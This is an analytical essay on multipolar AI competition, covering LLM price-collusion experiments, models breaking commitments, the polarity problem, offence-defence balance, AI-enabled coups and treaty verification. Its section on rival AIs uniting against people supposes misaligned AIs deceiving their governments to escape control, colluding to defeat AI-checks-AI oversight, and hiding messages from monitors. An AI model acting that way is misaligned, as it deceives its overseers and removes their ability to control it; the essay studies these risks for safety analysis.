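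Predicting what an opponent will do from its code is much harder outside mathematics. Programs in a 2013 tournament could read their opponents' code, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models seem to be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that examined an opponent's code and adapted to it. But those programs were short, whereas the behaviour of a large AI model depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret well. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that an owner might also change the code after the inspection. A military would be reluctant to show a rival the system it planned to use in a crisis, because the rival could study it for weaknesses.

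Without such checks, promises from today's models are not very reliable. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their stated commitments over ten rounds of several games, with copies of the same model playing each other. The table gives the average percentage for three games. In the first, diners who will split the bill decide how much to spend. In the second, players share a limited resource, and in the third, somebody has to make a sacrifice that benefits everyone.

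| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29 | 62 | 66 |

No model was reliable in all three kinds of negotiation, so a good record in one is a poor guide to the others. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also found that leading models readily broke public promises when doing so benefited them. However, the researchers wrote those promises for the models, so the test measured willingness to abandon a stated plan more than willingness to lie.

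An AI's record of honesty at low stakes can also mislead an opponent when the stakes rise. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, Claude's actions matched its stated intentions 84 percent of the time at the lowest levels of escalation. At the middle levels, 70 percent of the time, it acted more aggressively than it had announced.

### How language models kept prices high

AI systems can also cooperate without making promises. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The copies couldn't send messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should cooperate.

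Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The instructions that mentioned undercutting the competitor to win sales led to an average price of 1.69. The instructions that repeated the importance of profit led to even higher prices, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

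The models tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, which is how human cartels discourage cheating. This suggests that they didn't keep prices high just because they hadn't discovered that a cut would be profitable. They also wrote about wanting to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulation and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model charged substantially more, so this concern was at least part of the cause of the high prices.

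In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and the firms gained about 43 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. That was less than the firms had gained with GPT-4, but the problem persisted after two years of progress in AI.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether such cooperation survives when the sellers differ. They told some copies of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, to pursue long-run profit and others to consider only the present.

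| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Differences in patience or information weakened cooperation, and adding more sellers eventually did too. A difference in model size did not weaken it, and when a large model faced a smaller one, the price was still 21 percent above the competitive level because the large model led and the small one followed.

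Sellers that use models from different developers resemble rival powers more closely. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from a monopoly, and when all four used Gemini, they captured 72 percent. The figure was 24 percent for DeepSeek and zero for GPT, whose prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing two developers' models did not reduce collusion on average, but markets with one model from each of the four companies were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

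There is some evidence of the same problem outside the laboratory. After German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations. Lee adds that the increase occurred only where both stations had adopted the software. These algorithms were much simpler than language models.

Telling AI systems not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a written ban had no effect but outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. A regulator can enforce such a ban on petrol stations, but nobody has the same authority over two superpowers whose AI systems divide up a market at other countries' expense.

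### Whether rival AIs would unite against people

In the pricing experiments, the AI systems served their owners at customers' expense. A more frightening possibility is that rival systems could work together against their owners. Suppose an American AI and a Chinese AI both have goals that their developers would remove if they knew about them. Neither could escape human control alone, because people could use the other to help stop it, but together they might. Each could warn its own government that the other country was pulling ahead and that the only way to keep up was to give its own AI more freedom. If both governments did so, each would see the other's decision as confirmation of the warning.

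Thane Ruthenis argues for a version of this in "A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans", an essay that Raemon and Dakara list under multipolar scenarios. Cooperation between AI systems matters for safety even short of such an alliance. Hammond and colleagues point out that many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and these plans fail if the two cooperate.

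The usual reply to concerns about AI collusion is that systems with different goals have a reason to expose each other. Suppose an AI values complete control of the world at 1, and a joint takeover has a 40 percent chance of giving it half that value. Joining the plot is then worth 0.2 to the AI. If people would give it a reward worth more than 0.2 for revealing the plot, it should inform on its partner. It also risks its partner informing first.

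How well a deal with an AI works depends on what the AI wants. People could easily satisfy one that mainly wanted to keep running, but they couldn't offer much to one that wanted all the world's resources. The AI would also have to believe that people would keep their word. If they discovered that it had considered a takeover, they would have good reason to retrain it whatever they had promised, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

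A plot should be harder to hide the more AI systems it involves. If five systems each had an independent 30 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 83 percent. But if similar training had given them all the same flaw, the chance could be little more than 30 percent. Rival developers train their models on much of the same text and copy each other's methods, so their systems may be less independent of one another than the developers themselves are.

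AI systems plotting against people would also have to trust each other. Dividing the world between them would be another game of chicken, and each would fear that the other would take everything once people were out of the way. Readable code might solve that problem, just as it might help two governments keep a treaty. It would be much safer if people could also check the agreements that AI systems make.

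The pricing experiments support the reply only in part. Cooperation weakened when sellers had different aims, but it often survived when they came from different developers. Prices are also public, whereas AI systems plotting together would need to communicate without people noticing. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the older GPT-3.5. Both models are now obsolete, and newer ones may be better at both hiding and detecting messages.

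The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence that AI agents can act together without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart during the test, but many of them communicated and joined in the attack. But they all came from one developer and were working on the same kind of task. They had much less reason to betray one another than an American and a Chinese system would, so the incident doesn't show that rivals' systems would cooperate.

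## Whether several powers would last, and whether several are safer than one

Competition between AI powers would be short if the first to build very capable AI could quickly disable the others. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine how likely that is, a question they call the "polarity problem". They also argue that people would probably be safer with several AI powers than with one.

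### The lag-attack-defence model

Their model has two AIs that act for themselves and seek power. As soon as the first is able to, it starts preparing an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The second AI reaches the same stage after a lag and starts preparing a defence, which will stop any attack once it is ready. The first AI becomes the only power if

attack time < lag + defence time.

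For example, if an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AI lags by 15 days and its defence takes 3, it is safe from day 18 and both AIs survive. If the lag is 60 days, the attack comes a month before the second AI can do anything. Attackers have the advantage in this model, since a defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses. The time the AIs take to reach this stage doesn't matter, as long as it is the same for both.

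Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein represent each one with a bell curve that has a mean and a standard deviation. The table shows their two cases, taking the unit of time to be a day.

| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0.3% |

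In the slow-attack case, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack on average. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the attacker becomes the single winner only if the timing is 2.75 standard deviations better for it than expected. The defence is almost certain to be ready in time because the three standard deviations are so small. If all three were 10 days, the chance of a single winner would be 24 percent. Even a standard deviation of 10 days implies great confidence about the timing of something nobody has ever done.

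China is about six months behind, so an American attack would have to take less than six months plus the time China needed to prepare a defence. The leading companies are often only weeks apart. But states, unlike newly built AIs, may already have a defence. If Fearon is right that missile submarines will keep deterring attacks, China had its defence before the race began. The model is a much better fit for AIs that fight by hacking, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say they had cybersecurity in mind.

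An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 1 and leaving its rival alone at 0.5. If a failed attack would leave it with 0.4, it will attack when its chance of success is above 17 percent. If failure would leave it with nothing, it will attack only when that chance is above 50 percent. The threat of retaliation or lost trade can therefore keep several powers in existence. Having more rivals helps too, because an AI with a 90 percent chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 59 percent chance of beating them all, if the outcomes are independent.

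Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think an AI will be more cautious if it doesn't know whether it is ahead, since it might be attacked while planning its own attack. This seems to contradict Fearon's view that hidden strength causes wars, but Fearon's rivals are trying to make a deal, while the AIs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model never bargain. If the powers do negotiate, keeping them uncertain about each other's strength could easily make war more likely.

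### What makes the lag longer or shorter

The lag between the leader and the next developer tends to be short when many developers are working on similar systems. It could be long if progress comes in unpredictable jumps and only one developer makes the next jump.

Followers also catch up by copying. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build by publishing a graph showing that o1 did better when it had more computing power for this reasoning. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on its answers. IAPS expects China to follow American progress closely and to be good at espionage.

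Some of these leaks could stop. One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that if AIs did all the research, there would be no human employees for a foreign government to recruit. The leader's AI might also be better at stopping hackers than the follower's AI was at hacking. In that case, the lag would start to grow when it mattered most.

A constant lag can also give the leader a growing advantage. In an example from Bostrom that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and another three to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival completed the nine-month stage. The simple model leaves this out because in it a finished defence works however capable the attacker is, which probably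 favours the defender too much.

### Whether more investment helps attackers or defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, look at what happens when both sides spend more. Their main example is the search for software flaws. A flaw is useful to an attacker only if the defender hasn't found it and fixed it. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, the average number that only the attacker knows is

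*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*.

The table applies this to a system with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides tend to find different ones. With still more effort, the defender benefits because there are fewer flaws left for it to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line unless it is large enough. If AI makes searching for flaws much easier, they expect attackers to gain in the short run and defenders in the long run.

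The last column is less comforting, because even after the defender has found nine out of ten flaws, an attacker that needs only one still has a 90 percent chance of succeeding. An attacker that needs many is much worse off, but an AI trying to disable its only rival might need only one. Defenders do better if both sides' tools find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think AI might make more likely. They do worse if programmers keep adding new flaws or users are slow to install fixes. The open model that turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks took advantage of that delay.

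*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the long-run advantage depends on defenders spending the money, which large technology companies do and many other organisations may not. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of a cyber arms race, spending more doesn't always help, because attackers can use AI to wear down the defender's AI. The more AI the defender has, the more each attack can achieve. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the risk of a breach is very sensitive to how quickly defenders detect intruders relative to how quickly intruders get through, and that it is hard to say which side AI will speed up more.

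Missiles are an exception to Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, an average of 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Scaling up helps the attacker indefinitely, because a ship can't keep adding interceptors without them getting in each other's way. Drones may be different, since they can hover and coordinate.

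Biology may also favour attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a cure takes much longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a defender with a better AI than the attacker's might still not find a cure in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A pathogen would pose little danger to an AI, so this advantage threatens people more than it threatens rival AIs.

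*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which a shift towards defence doesn't always make the world safer. States do best when defence is much easier than attack, and worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because states then have to pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attackers have a big advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small, which is little reassurance if the loser is permanently disabled.

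### Winning by growing faster

A country might come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether the leader in AI could outgrow everyone else.

Under ordinary growth, an economy doesn't grow faster just because it is larger. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it would stay that way if both grew by 3 percent a year. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output directly into more workers, so a larger economy might also grow faster. Suppose an economy of size 60 grows by 6 percent a year, one of size 40 grows by 4 percent, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. With no trade or copying between them, the larger economy's share of the total rises from 60 percent to 69 percent after 10 years, 86 percent after 15 and 93 percent after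 16. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output before year 17, so something would have to slow growth before then.

Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much. Even if it did, the leader would have to start with more than half of the world's output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it together. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Forethought thinks an AI boom could raise the US share to around 70 percent, based on a comparison with Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution.

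The harder condition is keeping the technology in the United States. Most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad. An American AI might teach a German factory to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by American companies, which would make Americans poorer in the meantime. Forethought thinks that dominance through growth is possible only with a large and deliberate effort of this kind, most likely by an American-led bloc that extended today's chip controls.

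Members of such a bloc would also have to trust each other. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Some might foresee this and refuse to join. A shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear, and a single country wouldn't have the problem.

A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would be very hard to catch. But Forethought isn't sure that a country with 60 percent of the world's output could take much more than 60 percent of these resources.

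It also considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI. If the company acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If doubling took a year, as Forethought estimates for the period just after AGI, the company would need almost nine years, and its monopoly would probably be gone by then. According to a later note, faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves itself a great deal.

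Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses, which may be the biggest obstacle to this route. Economic growth is slower and more visible than a cyberattack, so rivals would have years to object. Countries falling behind would also have the same motive for preventive action as in any other shift in power.

### Whether numbers make AI safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several powers are safer than one. They begin by supposing that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI takes over, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If there are many AIs, about 10 percent of them will probably be on humanity's side. They think the second situation is better because people would have powerful advocates and could join coalitions, as small states do.

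Whether several AIs are safer than one depends on how many aligned AIs people need to protect them. If each of 20 independent AIs has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is. But if people need six aligned AIs to protect them from the rest, the chance falls to 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single AI. As the number of AIs grows, the aligned share is more likely to be close to a tenth, which makes people less safe if they need a larger share.

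The AIs' chances of being aligned might also not be independent, because developers use similar methods. In the middle row of this table, there is an 80 percent chance that a flaw in the common method makes every AI misaligned. If there is no such flaw, each AI has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, so each AI's overall chance is still 10 percent.

| Cause of misalignment | At least 1 of 20 aligned | At least 6 of 20 aligned |
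|---|---|---|
| Separate for each AI | 88% | 1% |
| Partly shared | 20% | 20% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% |

If the same cause determines whether every AI is aligned, 20 AIs are no safer than one. If the cause is only partly shared, and one aligned AI is enough to keep people safe, the sharing still removes most of the benefit of having many AIs. But it helps if people need several aligned AIs, because when one AI is aligned, the others are more likely to be aligned too.

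Today's models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

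Two AIs could share these factual mistakes and still have different goals. But the companies also use similar methods to shape their models' goals, so it would be rash to assume their failures will be independent.

Another difficulty comes from the model itself, since Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that alignment might make an AI slightly less capable. If alignment also takes extra time, the aligned AIs will tend to lag, and a misaligned leader could disable them before they had a defence, leaving the surviving group without the advocates.

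A war between AIs could also kill people even if the AIs didn't want to harm them, much as human wars kill civilians. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were common enough, gambling once on a single AI might be safer. Suppose a world of several powers has a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. Its chance of surviving falls below 50 percent after 69 years and below 10 percent after about 230. Several powers would therefore be a poor choice for the very long run unless they could make war less likely over time. For anyone alive today, they would still be much better than a single AI with a 10 percent chance of being aligned.

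### How a few people could seize control

A single power that stayed under human control could still be terrible for most people. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how the AI race might end, warns that this outcome would give a small number of people complete power over everyone else.

AI could enable a coup by replacing the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop one, as it did in Moscow in 1991. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI openly loyal to him. A company insider could secretly train its models to be loyal to himself, and they would stay loyal to him after the government bought them. Or a small group could have sole access to AI good enough at planning, persuasion and hacking to do what used to take a large organisation.

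Solving alignment wouldn't prevent any of this, because the AI would be doing what the person seizing power wanted. The steps might also look harmless at first. A president could automate the tax office, then the police and then the army, saying each time that he was saving money or keeping up with a foreign rival. He would then need to ignore the courts only once to take power.

Competition between AI companies inside a country helps protect its people. If several companies have equally good AI, the courts, the opposition and the press can use one company's models to check another's, and no one keeps sole access for long. Competition between countries protects people much less. If two dictators had AI armies, the world would be multipolar, but their citizens would be no freer. Rivalry between countries also gives governments a reason to concentrate AI in one secret project, and *Outcomes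 of the Geopolitical Singularity* points out that countries willing to watch and confine their researchers could hide such a project more easily.

Foreign rivals matter more for how long a tyranny lasts. Dictatorships have usually ended when the dictator died, his supporters deserted him or he lost a war. AI could help a regime survive his death or the loss of his supporters by passing on his instructions to loyal machines. If no other power were left in the world, the regime would never face defeat in war.

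*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised AI projects, gives further reasons to fear a single power: ruthless people would compete to run it, fewer outsiders would test its AI for deception, and there would be no other system to turn to if it failed. The essay also claims that unipolar governments have historically tended towards totalitarianism, but there has never been a world government, so its evidence can only come from countries that had foreign rivals. Bostrom, who did most to popularise the idea of a single power, has acknowledged some of these dangers. According to Big Think, he said that in such a world "all the eggs are in one basket".

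### The case for a single power

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom argues for a good singleton partly because it could end arms races and similar failures of coordination. No rival could gain an advantage over it by caring less about people, so it could also prevent the gradual decline he feared in *The Future of Human Evolution*.

A singleton could also limit itself to preventing wars and otherwise leave people alone. Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to assume that it would be rigid and meddlesome like a large bureaucracy. This addresses some of the fears about stagnation but not the fear of tyranny, because anything strong enough to stop every war is also strong enough to exceed its limits, and nobody could stop it.

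Destructive competition could also end without a single power in control. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi starts from changes such as the rise of agriculture, which spread through competition without anyone choosing them. He names three things that could, in principle, prevent a future shaped in this way: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders. A defensive advantage would work because a country that nobody can conquer can safely grow more slowly.

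The balance between attack and defence affects both questions. If defence is easy, several powers can last, and they have less reason to sacrifice their people to keep up. If attack is easy, several powers are dangerous for as long as they coexist, which may not be long. Bostrom's argument for a single power is strongest when attackers have the advantage, but that is also when rivals would fight hardest to become that power.

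### Between one power and many

The leading countries could build the most advanced AI together. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes one version of this, in which the nuclear-armed states move all frontier development to a single complex, inspect each other for secret projects, and build a superintelligence that serves all of their governments. The essay counts this as a multipolar outcome, though the governments would share one system. Sharing it might end the race without giving any one country control, but a flaw in the system would still affect everyone. People outside those governments would also depend on their rulers to take their interests into account.

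The essay gives rough odds for the alternatives:

| | Chance that the leading project attempts it | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One power | 2/3 | 1/4 | 17% |
| Several powers | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The remaining 58 percent is the chance of catastrophe. These numbers are one person's guesses, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the middle column. The reasoning behind that column is that a country trying to dominate needs secrecy and speed, which leave little time for safety and may provoke an attack.

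Alternatively, the powers could stay separate and unite against any that tried to dominate. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers coalitions of this kind among AI agents. If the strongest of several powers had 35 percent of the world's resources, the others would outweigh it by almost two to one as long as they stayed together. European states defeated Napoleon this way, but only after more than a decade and several failed coalitions. A coalition that needs months to form would be too late to stop an attack that takes six days, so this option also depends on attacks being slow.

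Governments could make a lasting balance more likely even before they know which kind of world they will get. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are fairly confident about measures that strengthen defences or make a failed attack worse for the attacker. They are much less sure about increasing the number of developers, which would shorten the lag but give people more AIs to watch and more chances to build a dangerous one. They see no such drawback in automatically detecting and repairing software flaws, which would help a lagging power survive and make it harder for a misaligned AI to take control from people.

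## Whether rivals can agree to hold back

Stronger defences would make it safer to live with rival AI powers, but they wouldn't stop the rivals from hurrying. To slow down together, the powers would need an agreement that each expected the others to keep.

### What an agreement needs

The rivals have to see the danger in roughly the same way, because one government that doubts it is enough to start a race. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model, accelerating against a steady rival gains a country 16, before subtracting *c*, the harm from the dangers. Suppose Washington puts *c* at 30 and Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does, and Washington, seeing this, will accelerate too.

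Rivals also need limits they can check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

An agreement will hold only if each country expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Suppose a country would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if inspectors caught it. It will keep the agreement if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 20 percent. But if it expects a secret superintelligence to let it dominate the world, and values that at 1,000, it will cheat unless that chance is above 96 percent. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage can make governments want an agreement, but it can also make the agreement harder to enforce.

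A simple freeze would also prevent the trailing country from ever catching up, so that country may prefer to keep racing, even with a poor chance of success, unless the leader offers it something in return.

### Trading technology for restraint

The leader could offer to share technology with rivals that agree to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), works out when such an offer would succeed. Its example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power.

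In the model, two states can do AI research in each period. Research costs 1, and it may produce a discovery, an accident that harms both states, or both. Every discovery is useful in itself, and any of them might produce "transformative AI", which ends the race. The states split the benefit of what they both know, while the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows.

Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets a growing stock of technology without doing any research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

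In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and a tenth of discoveries produce transformative AI. The winner then gets a payoff of 1 in every later period and the loser gets −4.

| Leader's head start | Leader | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would keep the deal | Would break it | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would keep the deal | Would keep the deal | No race |
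| 3 or more | Would break it | Would keep the deal | Race |

A follower only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader three discoveries ahead has little to fear from a race, so it would rather keep its discoveries than share them. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

In this example, even a follower that is far behind would not drop out on its own, because it expects to gain more from research than it loses. It loses 1.25 from each period of research, including the expected harm from its own accidents, and gains future benefits worth about 3.4 on average. A distant follower would give up if discoveries were worth much less, so a large lead would be enough to prevent a race. If discoveries were worth much more, no gap would make a deal possible.

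Paying the follower to stay out wouldn't work as well. The follower could take a single large payment and race anyway. With regular payments, the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to lose, and the follower would foresee this. Sharing technology, by contrast, keeps the follower close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The deal can also work despite some cheating. A follower could hide a little research, but a project large enough to win would probably show in its hiring and purchases.

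The agreement's weak point is that the follower has to accept coming second in the race for transformative AI. In the example, it agrees because it would probably lose anyway. A government that expected the winner to overthrow it would be much harder to persuade, since nobody could enforce the winner's promises afterwards.

Civilian nuclear aid is also easier to separate from weapons than ordinary AI is from dangerous AI, but even that separation has failed. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Still, Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though protection by nuclear-armed allies explains part of that.

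Nobody knows whether China's six-month lag on Epoch AI's index corresponds to one discovery in the model or ten. The leading American companies are often only weeks apart, so they seem too close for a deal of this kind. American policy towards China has mostly done the opposite, restricting the technology China can get.

### What inspectors could check

Advanced AI needs large numbers of chips, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Later, the chips themselves might prove where they are.

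*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check what chips are doing, which counting them doesn't reveal. Devices on a data centre's network cables would record what goes in and out, and the owner would commit to a record of the work. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work on isolated computers to see whether they give the same results.

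If 1 percent of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent were false, the chance would fall to 26 percent, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 percent. Random checks make it hard to disguise a large training run as customer service, but they don't help find undeclared data centres.

Developers would also worry about inspectors stealing their secrets. An article in Lawfare argues that software can solve this problem better than people can, because both sides can read an inspection program in advance and confirm that it will reveal only the agreed answer. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this.

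*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that with serious effort, countries could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to run the checks. Existing equipment is much more modest. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), the company is building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips, and another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team trying to defeat its test system. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants American companies and government to build one fully verifiable data centre.

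Algorithms are much harder to control, because a researcher can carry one abroad on a memory stick or in his head. Better algorithms also weaken limits on chips over time. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. The Oxford report's summary adds that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices face severe political obstacles in sensitive areas such as weapons. A military might let inspectors into a data centre but is unlikely to let them examine its drones.

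### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to put a dangerous new technology under international control failed, and technical difficulties were not the main reason. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

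The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the United States destroying its bombs first and the controls coming later. It also refused to give up its veto and objected to foreign inspections. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

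The plan had inspections and penalties, but it would have required Moscow to stop while Washington still had the weapon, and Moscow had little reason to believe that Washington would later give it up. Moscow also had spies inside the American programme and good reason to think it could catch up, so it resembled the follower that is one discovery behind.

An AI agreement might avoid this problem because China already has advanced AI, so both sides could take matching steps. The United States and the Soviet Union did that in 1987, when they agreed to destroy a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check. By then, however, they had been roughly equal in nuclear strength for more than a decade, and neither expected a new missile to decide the contest.

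### Two proposals from 2026

In January 2026, Forethought published a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill for a global convention on the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI greatly speeds up technological progress. That July, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposed a far longer slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, has written about commitment races.

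| | MacAskill's convention | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Experts decide that the explosion is beginning | The US and China make a deal |
| Length | One month, perhaps longer | About ten years |
| Who sets the terms | Mostly the United States | The two governments together |
| Cost of refusing or cheating | No seat at the convention | Loss of new data centres |

MacAskill wants the United States to promise in advance that it will pause frontier AI for a month when an expert panel, guided by technical tests and economic data, judges that the threshold has been reached. Countries that verifiably paused too, and didn't steal American models in the meantime, could send delegates to draft treaties on issues such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, and how to protect democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police.

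A country that paused would lose little. If the United States is six months ahead of China, it would still be at least five months ahead after pausing alone for a month. The panel's announcement would also give politicians a clear moment to act, which gradual progress might never provide.

But a month is very little time to negotiate treaties. Governments spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. MacAskill expects AI to help with the drafting and countries to do much of the work beforehand. He also admits the treaties might lack force, because the United States could soon be too powerful for anyone to make it comply. He suggests countries could agree to build the next stage of AI together, which would make the treaties harder to abandon. If the panel raised a false alarm, governments might ignore its next warning.

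Plan A is a story about how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, written as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Kokotajlo gives its four principles in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments would forbid runaway AI research, make companies publish how they train their models, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the arrangement reversible.

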